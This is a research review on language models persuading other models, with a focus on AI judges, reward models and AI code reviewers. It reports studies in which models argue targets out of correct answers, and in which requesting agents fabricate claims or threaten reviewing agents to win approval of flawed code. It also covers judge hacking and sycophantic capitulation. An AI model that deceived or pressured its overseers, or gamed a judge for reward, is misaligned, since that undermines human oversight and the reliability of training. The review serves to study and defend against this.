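# Language models persuading other language models, and what this means for oversight by AI judges

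## What does it mean for one model to persuade another, and why does oversight depend on it?

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions or carries out tasks by generating text. People used to check this output themselves, but language models now do a growing share of the checking. They grade other models' answers, supply the rewards used to train models, and review code written by AI agents. The text they check may contain a plausible argument for something false, so researchers have begun to measure how easily one model can argue another out of a correct answer.

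In such an experiment, the persuader is the model (or person) that argues for an answer, and the target is the model whose answer the persuader tries to change. A model judge is a language model that grades an answer or decides between answers or arguments. It becomes a target when the material it is given argues for a particular verdict.

Suppose someone asks a model which planet in the solar system has the hottest surface, and it correctly answers Venus. It then reads a paragraph in which a second model argues for Mercury. The second model points out that Mercury orbits at little more than half Venus's distance from the Sun and that sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so each square metre of Mercury receives about three and a half times as much light. It adds that Venus's white clouds reflect about three quarters of the light that reaches them, and that Mercury's day side reaches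 430 °C. When asked again, the first model changes its answer to Mercury. Every premise in the paragraph is true, but the second model left out Venus's thick carbon dioxide atmosphere, which keeps the planet's surface at about 465 °C day and night.

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this pattern in *Who Flips?*. They had a model write an argument for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a fresh session, they asked the target model the question, kept only the cases where it answered correctly, showed it the argument and asked again. A target's flip rate is the share of its initially correct answers that it abandons after seeing the argument. Flip rates ranged from 17.5% to 97.3% across their seven models.

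### Reasons, falsehoods, threats and mere disagreement

A target can change its answer for several reasons, and they call for different remedies. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines three ways one AI agent may steer another. Persuasion works through information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning, so that it comes to prefer what the persuader wants. The paragraph about Mercury is persuasion in this sense. Deception supplies false premises, such as a reading of only 300 °C on Venus from an invented space probe. Coercion changes the target's incentives through threats and the penalties that back them up, as when one agent says it will file a damaging report unless another changes its answer.

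Sycophancy is agreeing with someone because they object or express a view, however good or bad their reasons are. For example, a user writes "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and the model abandons its answer, Venus, although the user has given no argument about planets.

Definitions of persuasion vary. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses the term to cover both open appeals to reason and manipulation, including deception. A narrower sense is more useful for thinking about judges, because checking facts would help a judge misled by an invented measurement but not one misled by a slanted selection of true facts, which needs to detect what was left out.

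These categories are hard to separate in experiments, partly because persuaders do not stay within their instructions. Smith and colleagues told models to win approval for a request by persuasion and forbade them to fabricate anything. In their three oversight scenarios, 57% of the transcripts still contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% when the models had no instruction to influence anyone. The transcripts with false claims from the persuasion condition accounted for 62% of the approvals. When the researchers excluded them, the measured effect of persuasion stayed about the same, so the false claims do not explain all of it. Threats were just as hard to isolate, because models that threatened nearly always argued their case as well, and the agents that gave way never cited the threat as their reason.

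The line between persuasion and sycophancy is blurred for a different reason. As Nikeghbal and colleagues point out, a message such as "I think you're wrong" conveys social pressure, but it is also weak evidence, because people who object are sometimes right. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models respond to the pressure or the evidence. They added a statement supporting a wrong option to factual questions and varied its source. Models followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than they followed the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer, so that it had no user to please, made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy on factual questions is largely a failure of ordinary updating, in which models give a bare assertion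 more weight than it deserves. The user may still have some special influence, since an unsupported claim moved models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. If Shapira and colleagues are broadly right, sycophancy and susceptibility to argument differ more in degree than in kind.

### A good judge has to discriminate

A model that never changed its answer would have a flip rate of zero, but it would be a bad judge, because some of the arguments it reads are correct and some of its first answers are wrong. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an early experiment on models that reverse themselves under challenge, warned that a "stubborn" model would get the best possible score on the test and still be undesirable to its users. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) set out to train models to resist harmful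 persuasion and accept helpful persuasion.

| | The judge moves | The judge holds |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is right | Correction: a wrong verdict becomes a right one | Stubbornness: the judge keeps its error |
| The argument is wrong | Capitulation: a right verdict becomes a wrong one | Resistance: the judge keeps its right verdict |

The flip rate in *Who Flips?* covers only initially correct answers, so it describes only the bottom row. Counting all changed answers is worse because it combines corrections with capitulations, which Huang and Zhang (2026) criticise in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) use two rates instead in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. The first is how often a model gives up an initially correct answer when a user objects without offering new information. The second is how often it corrects an initially wrong answer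 after reading a note with relevant evidence. A good model scores low on the first rate and high on the second.

Researchers have found it difficult to train models to resist bad persuasion without making them less willing to accept good corrections. When Ma and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to withstand pressure on a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it yielded to bare objections fell by 32.9 percentage points. But the rate at which it corrected its errors when shown good evidence also fell, by around 50 points. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had earlier found the same overcorrection in models trained only to resist, and got better results by training on both cases where the model should resist and cases where it should accept persuasion. Joint training also helped Ma and colleagues, although it did not remove the conflict on every dataset.

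The same tension shows up between unaltered models. Shapira and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions where half of the suggested answers were right and half were wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Neither model discriminates well by the standard of the table, although Opus 5's lower rate with users makes it look like the safer judge. Opus 5 passed over many good corrections, and Sonnet 5 accepted nearly everything from that source, whether right or wrong.

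One objection to that standard comes from Shapira and colleagues, who hold that a change of mind should be assessed by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is true, because the model has no access to the answer key. A reader who trusts a textbook that turns out to be wrong has not reasoned badly. This is a reasonable way to judge the model's rationality, but someone who relies on the judge's grades still suffers the consequences of a wrong grade, even if the judge had good reason to give it. The target in the Mercury case also has less excuse than the textbook reader, since its first answer suggests that it already knew enough to reject the argument.

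### Where models judge models

The oldest of the three main uses is grading. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard model judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item to be judged, C is context such as a marking scheme or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict, which can be a score, a preference between two answers or a written critique. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and to filter training data, because a model can judge far more answers than people can, faster and at lower cost. The judge has no information about the case beyond x and C, and the model being judged wrote x, so it can use x to persuade the judge. Some newer judges run code or search for sources before they decide, which gives them evidence that the judged model did not supply, although the survey reports that the gains from these methods are uneven.

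Judges also supply rewards in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a high reward. In the version that made chatbots usable, people compared pairs of answers and their preferences determined the reward. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead of people to make these comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the change as replacing the probability that a human prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with the probability that an AI evaluator does. Its leading example is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and an AI evaluator then picks the better of two answers.

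In *SIGMA* (2026), a method for training a model to follow a written specification of its behaviour, the model acts as its own judge. It checks each answer against one criterion at a time, and the reward is the share of criteria it marks as met. *QUEST* (2026) describes training agents to research a question and write a report, with a model judge scoring the open-ended tasks. Its developers give the judge a reference report to calibrate the scores. When they removed the reference report in an early test, the judge gave about half of the responses close to the maximum score, which suggests that a judge can be too generous without one.

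The third use is reviewing AI agents' work. Programmers propose changes to shared code through "pull requests", which others can examine before the change goes in. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, had at least one review by an AI. Fewer than a hundred of those were from the first quarter of 2025, compared with more than 80,000 from the third. Their data do not show whether a person also reviewed them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, distinguished AI reviewers from human ones in a smaller sample from better-known projects. Most AI-written pull requests in that sample had no recorded review, and among those that did, 59% had only AI reviewers.

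Companies differ in how much authority they give the reviewer. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that looks for bugs in nearly every pull request at the company, but a human still decides whether to approve it. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex describes a setting in which a second agent, instead of a person, decides whether Codex may act outside its restricted workspace.

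### Oversight by weaker judges, and the worry about it

These uses are part of the larger problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone, because there is too much of it or it is too hard. Methods for doing this are called scalable oversight, and many of them give the supervisor help from other models. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer to a judge and nobody argues against it. In debate, two models argue against each other and a judge decides. In the Venus example, the hope is that an opponent would have mentioned the atmosphere. (Some researchers also use "debate" for a discussion in which several models try to agree on an answer, without a judge.) *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a form of debate in which the opponent is a critic, a model that checks another model's answer, tells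 the judge what it found, and may agree with the answer. The paper treats consultancy and debate as ways of producing training rewards, so the quality of the arguments a judge hears directly affects what the next model learns.

The worry about relying on model judges rests on three claims. The first is that wrong arguments can persuade the judges. The second is that training then rewards whatever persuades them, whether or not it is sound. The third is that stronger models argue better, so the problem would grow as the supervised systems improve. Each claim is empirical and needs its own evidence.

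Smith and colleagues tested whether wrong arguments move judges in a setting close to real oversight. One agent asked another to approve something that the rules gave grounds to reject, such as code with a known type of security flaw, and the reviewing agent had access to the relevant policy. Instructing the requesting agent to persuade raised the approval rate by 19 percentage points on average, instructing it to deceive raised the rate by 31, and instructing it to coerce raised it by 6. Part of the rise may come from persistence, because agents with these instructions could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the reviewer's first decision.

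When a judge's verdicts are used as training rewards, their effect depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts as correct. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a good one, because rejection merely withholds a reward, while rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. If a judge tends to accept wrong answers that come with a confident derivation, training on its verdicts could make such derivations more common. Learning to win approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking. Consistent errors would be easier to exploit than scattered ones, so a judge's average accuracy isn't enough to determine how much harm it would do as a source of rewards.

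The claim that stronger models argue better has mixed support. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models. Most of the tests of rational argument ranked the models roughly by general capability, but most of the tests of manipulation did not, partly because the more capable models often refused to take part. The rankings from the eight reliable tests agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25. Smith and colleagues also found no clear order of persuasive ability among their models. More capable models are also better judges, so the danger depends on the capability gap, meaning how much stronger the judged model is than its judge. Developers partly control this gap through their choice of judge. For example, the judge that scored open-ended reports for *QUEST* had only about four billion parameters, which is small for a current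 language model.

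## How often can one model argue another out of a correct answer?

The flip rates of 17.5% to 97.3% in *Who Flips?* come from an experiment with four-option multiple-choice questions. Nikeghbal and colleagues drew 2,052 questions evenly from the 57 subjects of MMLU, a widely used test that ranges from elementary mathematics to professional law. They told a model to make the strongest possible case for a wrong option in exactly one, three, five or ten sentences. The argument had to open by stating that this option was correct, explain why the others were wrong and avoid hedging. A model that could not write such an argument could decline with a set phrase.

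After the target answered correctly in a fresh session, the researchers told it that some reasoning supported another choice, showed it the argument and asked, "what is then the correct answer?" In the main condition, the same model had written the argument earlier, but the researchers did not tell the target this. The range therefore describes pairs in which the persuader and target were copies of the same model. Separate runs paired different models.

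### How the flip rate is calculated

For arguments of k sentences, the definition is:

flip rate(k) = Pr[ a_final ≠ a* | a_first = a*, R(q, x, k) exists ]

Here a* is the correct answer to question q, a_first and a_final are the target's answers before and after the challenge, and R(q, x, k) is the argument for wrong option x. The conditions after the vertical bar limit the count to questions the target answered correctly at first and options for which the persuader wrote an argument.

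Suppose a target answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Those 80 questions have 240 wrong options, and the persuader declines to argue for 40 of them, which leaves 200 challenges. The target keeps its correct answer in 150 challenges, switches to the option the argument supports in 45, and switches to another wrong option in 5. Its flip rate is 50/200, or 25%. This calculation leaves out the 20 questions the target initially got wrong. The five switches to an unsupported option count as flips, even though the argument did not convince the target of its conclusion.

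The table gives the results for all seven models, in per cent. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four argument lengths, and the rest are for ten-sentence arguments only.

| Target | Own argument, anonymous | Own argument, labelled as its own | Own argument, anonymous, ten sentences | Other models' arguments | Strongest arguments (MAXFLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
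| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 | 71.9 | 61.7 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 | 45.8 | 48.8 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 23.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 | 20.7 | 18.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 13.6 | 28.1 |
| Mean | 48.7 | 55.7 | 50.2 | 48.6 | 61.5 |

### Large differences between targets and subjects

How much a model knows does not explain these differences. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, was eligible for a challenge on 78% of the questions, meaning that it answered correctly and we had at least one argument to show it. The larger Qwen3.5-35B was eligible on 83%. The two would score similarly on an ordinary test, but the smaller one flipped almost four times as often. Larger models were more stable within the Qwen family, but not across families. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B flipped nearly twice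 as often as Qwen3.5-9B, which is about an eighth of its size.

The length of the argument mattered much less. Averaged over the seven models, the flip rate was 48.4% for one-sentence arguments and 50.2% for ten-sentence ones. The two smaller Qwen models flipped about ten points more often with ten sentences than with one, while the three most stable models flipped slightly less often, though those slight decreases could be due to chance. A one-sentence argument that has to begin by declaring the wrong option correct has little room for reasons, so the targets may have been responding largely to the declaration.

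The flip rate varied almost as much by subject as by model. Averaged over all models, lengths and labels, it ran from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. Eight of the ten most stable subjects were in science, technology or mathematics, whereas security studies, professional law and moral scenarios all had rates above 74%. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that models can verify answers to mathematical and scientific questions, while questions that call for interpretation make it easier to build a plausible case for another answer. Some flips in moral disputes may also be less clearly mistakes, since the official answers are debatable. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly reports that the two most susceptible models changed their chosen action almost half of the time in ambiguous moral scenarios, but that persuasion largely failed in less ambiguous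 ones. This is a problem for oversight, because developers most need model judges for open-ended work that can't be checked by calculation.

Every model's flip rate rose when the researchers added one sentence telling the target that it had produced the reasoning itself in an earlier session, when asked the same question. The average rise was 7.1 percentage points. It reached 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B and stayed below one point for Gemma-4-26B and for Llama-3.1-8B, which had almost no room to rise. The arguments were identical in both conditions, so their content cannot explain the difference. Nikeghbal and colleagues think that models tend to defer to their own earlier output to stay consistent. A more charitable explanation is possible, because the added sentence was true but left out that the researchers had ordered the model to defend the wrong option. A target could reasonably infer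 that it had once reached a different conclusion by itself, which would be a reason to doubt its present answer.

Targets whose first answers were longer or more hedged were more likely to change them when challenged. The arguments that targets resisted contained more confident wording than the ones that succeeded.

How often a model declined to argue for a wrong answer did not predict how well it resisted such arguments. Llama-3.1-8B declined 41.3% of requests to defend a wrong option, more than any other model, but it gave up its correct answer in nearly every challenge. GPT-5.1 declined 0.1% of requests and was among the models less likely to change their answers. So a developer can't assume that a model that declines to write misleading arguments will be a robust judge.

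### Does it matter which model writes the argument?

Nikeghbal and colleagues also showed each target ten-sentence arguments by the other six models. On average, targets flipped on 48.6% of these arguments and on 50.2% of their own, so other models' arguments were not stronger in general. The difference varied by target. Qwen3.5-4B flipped 10.2 percentage points less often on other models' arguments than on its own, while Llama-3.3-70B flipped 4.0 points more often.

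Flip rates in the grid depended mostly on the target, whose identity explained 76.7% of the variance. The persuader's identity explained 12.0% and the subject 9.3%. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* likewise found that models differ far more in how easily they are persuaded than in how well they persuade. This is fairly good news for someone setting up a model judge, who can usually choose the judge but may not be able to choose the persuader. The exact shares depend on the sample, however. A set of models that includes one target at 99% and another at 14% will give the target a large share. Among judges of similar robustness, the persuader would account for more of the variance.

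The models that were hardest to persuade also wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments. GPT-5.1, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B flipped on no more than about 18% of other models' arguments, while their own arguments flipped other models at least 57% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 99% and 24%. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring, which leaves out cases where a model argued against itself. Every other model therefore got to argue against Llama-3.1-8B, the easiest target, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. Judging by the targets' average flip rates, that alone would put it roughly 14 points behind GPT-5.1 as a persuader. The actual gap is at least 33 points, so its arguments were also less persuasive. This matters for the worry about capability gaps, because a strong model could give a weaker judge a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

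Nikeghbal and colleagues built a harder test, MAXFLIP, by keeping only the argument that had flipped the most models on each question. The average flip rate rose from 50.2% to 61.5%. Qwen3.5-9B's rate rose most, by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.1's rose by only 2.4, which could be due to chance.

These gains are probably too large, because the researchers selected the arguments and measured their strength on the same seven models. Suppose that all the arguments were equally good and each target had a 50% chance of flipping. Seven persuaders and three wrong options give up to 21 arguments per question, and one of them would flip most of the targets by luck. Selecting that argument would push the measured flip rate well above 50%. Scoring the arguments on a model that had no part in the selection would avoid this problem. The comparison also mixes the choice of argument with the choice of wrong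 option, because the ordinary flip rate averages over all three wrong options, while MAXFLIP keeps only the one that worked best. Even so, the selected arguments fairly represent what a persuader could achieve if it could try many arguments on one judge and keep the most effective one.

### What the experiment leaves open

Nikeghbal and colleagues report no control in which they simply asked the question again, although models sometimes reverse correct answers when a user merely questions them, as *Are You Sure?* found. The wording of the challenge makes this omission more serious, because telling a model that the reasoning supports another choice and then asking what is "then" correct hints that the answer should change. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero, which removes most random variation between answers but not the influence of the prompt. Repeating the question without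 an argument, or with an irrelevant paragraph, would have shown how many flips occur without the argument. As reported, the flip rates measure the effect of the whole challenge. The 7.1-point effect of self-attribution is better supported, because the prompts in that comparison differed only in the added sentence.

The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, though the prompts still allowed some thinking before the final answer. The 23.4% figure for GPT-5.1 may therefore not apply to the model as people use it for difficult work. Models wrote all the arguments, so the experiment cannot show whether human-written ones would have been more or less persuasive.

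Finally, the experiment covers only movement away from the truth. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) measured movement in both directions, using questions from a harder version of MMLU. Each target received three successive appeals, most written by the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini. The appeals argued for a wrong option if the target's first answer was right, and for the right option if it was wrong. After three misleading appeals, GPT-4o had abandoned 51.1% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B 96.7%. After three appeals for the truth, GPT-4o had corrected 85.3% of its errors and Llama-3.1-8B 98.7%.

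Llama-3.1-8B went along with nearly everything, true or false. GPT-4o distinguished true from false to some extent, but the difference between 85.3% and 51.1% probably overstates how well it did so. Models tend to be least certain about the questions they get wrong, so they would change those answers more easily even if they could not tell a good argument from a bad one. Tan and colleagues also found that newer models were not always harder to mislead. Qwen2-7B gave up 67.8% of its correct answers, and its successor Qwen2.5-7B gave up 89.7%.

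### The same question with a different measure

The flip rate of a given model depends heavily on the procedure. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, represent a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an object o, for example "Eugen Roth", "worked in the city of" and "Munich". The persuader receives a false object o*, in this case Paris, and writes a message m in its favour. The target, which they call the listener, reads the message and completes the fact. The persuader's success rate is the expected value, over all the facts, of an indicator that equals 1 when the listener names the false object and 0 otherwise:

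P(persuader) = E[ 1( listener(m, s, r) = o* ) ]

The listener's resistance is 1 − P. The success rate P differs from the flip rate in two respects. It does not require the listener to have known the right answer, so a model that had no idea where Roth worked counts as persuaded when it says Paris, which raises the rate. It also ignores switches to any wrong answer other than o*, which lowers the rate.

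Ju and colleagues tested four models on 1,919 such facts, with each model in turn as persuader and listener. Even the best persuader averaged barely over 50%, and GPT-4o was by far the most resistant listener. When Llama-3.1-8B read its own arguments, it accepted the falsehood in only 29% of cases, whereas in *Who Flips?* it flipped 97.3% of the time. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this gap. Ju and colleagues attribute the model's weak arguments to its safety training, while Nikeghbal and colleagues dropped the cases in which a model declined to argue. The *Who Flips?* prompt also suggested that a different option was correct. Neither figure should therefore be taken as a general measure of how easily Llama-3.1-8B is persuaded.

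Ju and colleagues mainly wanted to improve the persuader. They gave it eleven techniques from psychology, such as appeals to authority, flattery and fluent wording. Asking for fluent wording raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate against itself from 29% to 41%, but flattery usually backfired. No technique was best for every model and topic. They then trained three of the models to prefer messages that had worked. They describe the improvement as significant, but their figures are modest. When the trained models were not told to use a particular technique, two gained less than two points and the third lost 3.6.

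More recent models are much more persuasive, at least when they agree to argue for the false claim. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran an adapted version of this test with fifteen models as persuaders and OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini as the target. The strongest models usually would not argue for a falsehood. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused or corrected the claim in 84% of its paragraphs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected it in 64%. But when GPT-5.6 Sol did support the false claim, the target accepted it 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. The falsehoods that a model agrees to defend may be the more believable ones, which would inflate its acceptance rate.

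These figures cover models from 2026 only as persuaders, so they do not show how often the same models would give up a correct answer. The targets in *Who Flips?* do not include the strongest current models. The figures given earlier for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 are more recent, but they concern bare suggestions rather than arguments. It would be risky to assume that newer judges flip less often merely because they know more, since knowledge and stability were only weakly related among the seven models in *Who Flips?*.

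### Persuasion over a conversation

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion in conversations where the target could reply, unlike a judge that reads a single argument. The target first rated its agreement with a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The persuader then sent either one message or up to four, and the target rated its agreement again at the end. Of the claims, 961 were matters of opinion and 817 were wrong answers to factual questions.

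Their measure divides the change in the target's rating by the largest change possible in that direction. If the rating rises, the score is (final − initial) / (5 − initial), and if it falls, the score is (final − initial) / (initial − 1). A target that moves from 2 to 4 scores 2/3, because it rose two points out of a possible three. A target that moves from 4 to 3 scores −1/3. Unlike a flip rate, the measure records partial changes of mind and attempts that backfire.

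Longer conversations generally made targets easier to persuade, although for most persuaders the first two messages had the largest effect. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were over 50% more resistant to factual falsehoods than any other target. On matters of opinion, GPT-4o had no such lead, and in longer conversations it was easier to persuade than GPT-4o-mini. A persuader's effectiveness changed little between opinions and falsehoods, which fits the finding that the target matters more than the persuader.

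Bozdag and colleagues also found that agreement with false claims dropped when the target gave its final rating. They think that in some conversations a strong target persuaded a weak persuader to defend the correct view, so the target reported agreeing with it until the final prompt reminded the target of the original claim. Other targets may have gone along with the persuader without changing their view. In either case, a mid-conversation rating can exaggerate how far the target has moved.

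The measure relies on targets to report their own views, so the researchers checked those reports. A human annotator read 125 of the conversations and agreed with the target's report of its stance (support, oppose or neutral) 76% of the time. The researchers also asked each model for its opinion on the same claims several times, with no persuader involved. The initial rating matched the most frequent answer in 57% to 75% of cases for four of the five models, but in only 16% for Llama-3.1-8B. That model's ratings changed a good deal without any argument, which shows why it is useful to include a control that repeats the question without a persuader.

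### One misleading model in a group

Models sometimes discuss a question and then vote on the answer, so a persuader may face several targets at once. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied groups of three copies of the same model over three rounds. Two copies tried to answer correctly, and the third had instructions to persuade them of a wrong answer. On MMLU questions, the accuracy of the majority vote fell by 29.6 percentage points between the first and last round for GPT-3.5 and by 25.4 for Llama 3 8B. For GPT-4o, the strongest model at the time, it fell by only 6.0 points, and on legal questions its groups' accuracy rose by 8.8 points.

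These losses differ from flip rates because the persuader holds one of the three votes and needs to convert only one of the other two models to secure a majority for the wrong answer. A moderate flip rate can therefore considerably reduce a small panel's accuracy. Larger groups were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell by a similar amount over the rounds. More discussion did not help either, and models that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back in runs of up to nine rounds.

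Amayuelas and colleagues also strengthened the persuader by having it draft several arguments and use the one that a separate scoring model ranked most convincing. With this change, the GPT-4o groups went from gaining 2.6 points on questions about common misconceptions to losing 5.0. As a defence, they warned the honest models that a participant might try to mislead them. This generally raised accuracy, but not for every model, and they concluded that a warning alone was not enough.

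## What makes a model easier or harder to persuade?

Experiments often differ in too many ways to show why a model resists persuasion in one but not in another. Some researchers have therefore varied one condition at a time, such as how the argument reaches the model.

### Replying to a model or showing it both answers

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared two ways of presenting the same disagreement. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and had each model reason step by step before answering. For each target model, they then picked questions that another model had answered differently, choosing them so that the target was right about half the time. The opposing argument was the other model's reasoning, which it had not written to persuade.

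In one condition, the target received this reasoning as the user's next message and had to choose a final answer. In the other, the target acted as a judge. It saw the question and both answers in a fresh prompt, without being told that one answer was its own, and decided which was correct. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each target adopted the opposing answer.

| Target | Target right at first: reply | Target right at first: side by side | Target wrong at first: reply | Target wrong at first: side by side |
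|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3 | 43.4 | 91.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7 | 35.5 | 89.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.5 | 56.1 | 80.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6 | 25.7 | 80.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 45.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8 | 35.7 | 46.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 | 13.4 | 49.0 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 20.8 | 16.3 | 48.1 | 39.7 |
| Mean | 45.2 | 31.1 | 66.4 | 55.7 |

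Every model except GPT-4o-mini gave way more often to a reply than in the side-by-side format, although DeepSeek-V3's differences could be due to chance. On average, models in the side-by-side format abandoned correct answers 14 percentage points less often, but they also corrected wrong ones 11 points less often. Kim and Khashabi measure net benefit as the gap between these two rates, which rose only from 21.1 to 24.6 points. The format therefore made models less willing to switch, but only slightly better at recognising when they should.

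Some of this difference may come from extra analysis rather than framing. The judge prompt included an instruction to analyse both lines of reasoning before deciding, whereas the reply included only a request for a one-letter answer.

Presenting an argument in a conversation rather than a fresh prompt seems to make some models much easier to persuade and others harder. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked models to decide disputed court cases without hearing any arguments. They then presented an argument for the losing side, either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to the model's decision. With a large reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases in the fresh prompt and 55% in the conversation. The rate rose by at least 31 percentage points in all four Claude configurations. It fell for GPT-5.1,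 from 17% to 11% at medium reasoning effort, and for the large DeepSeek and Qwen models.

Suttle and Lillis had expected a model's earlier decision to act as an anchor, and the GPT, DeepSeek and large Qwen results fit that expectation. They attribute Claude's pattern to sycophancy that models acquire when developers train them to be helpful. Both influences could be present in any conversation, and their relative strength could depend on the model.

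This matters when the judged model can answer back, for example when a coding agent disputes a reviewer's objection. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) treats the conversation after the verdict, δ, as an additional input to the judge. A judge is unstable if its preference between the same two answers changes when only δ changes. Kim and Khashabi recommend moving such a disagreement to a new session and presenting it as an evaluation. That would probably help with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o-mini show that it is not a safe rule for every judge.

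The wording of a reply can matter more than the reasons in it. When Kim and Khashabi sent a formally worded message containing only the rival answer, targets adopted that answer 24.1% of the time. Adding the full reasoning raised this to 56.1%. But a blunt remark such as "The answer should be C", with no reasoning, succeeded 84.5% of the time and made targets abandon 75.7% of their correct answers. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to casual assertiveness. However, the formal message also included an instruction to take the target's "prior analysis" into account, and targets could have read the blunt remark as a correction from someone who knew the answer.

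The quality of the reasoning still had some influence. Kim and Khashabi had a separate model score both arguments on a 25-point scale in 319 of the full-reasoning cases. On average, the opposing argument scored 0.9 points higher than the target's own when the target switched, and 2.6 points lower when it held firm.

### What reasoning does for each side

Developers can switch the reasoning mode of some models on and off. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used this to study the persuader's reasoning and the target's separately. They paired seven models, in ten configurations, on MMLU questions that the target had answered correctly. The persuader had to assume that a wrong option was true and explain why it made sense. Their persuasion rate counts only switches to that option, so it is somewhat stricter than a flip rate.

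Zhao and colleagues tested whether reasoning could help a persuader by improving its argument or by giving the target more to read. They compared persuaders that sent only a finished argument with persuaders that also sent the reasoning behind it. Sharing the reasoning raised the persuasion rate by 21 percentage points on average. Reasoning that the persuader kept private did not reliably help. Compared with no reasoning, it lowered the rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 points for the small model Hunyuan-7B.

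The researchers then replaced the shared reasoning with other text for one pair of small models, with Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the target. They used padding, random text or a repeated conclusion, each as long as the reasoning it replaced.

| Text sent with the argument | Persuasion rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3 |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8 |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3 |
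| Random text | 61.6 |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on the same question | 32.4 |

For this target, meaningless padding was nearly as effective as the persuader's reasoning. Length mattered little in *Who Flips?*, but its longest arguments had ten sentences, whereas the text added to the argument here averaged 362 tokens (words or parts of words). The content still made some difference, since adding Gemini's reasoning made the argument less persuasive than adding nothing. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. The stronger model's reasoning may instead have revealed that the promoted option was wrong, in which case it helped the target.

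Reasoning made target models somewhat harder to persuade. When Zhao and colleagues turned on the targets' reasoning mode, the persuasion rate fell on average by 3.4 points against a finished argument and by 10.4 points against an argument that included the persuader's reasoning. Telling models without a reasoning mode to think step by step had a smaller effect. In all these tests the correct answer was option A and the promoted one was D, so a preference for certain letters may have affected the rates. Swapping the two positions changed the rates but not the pattern across models.

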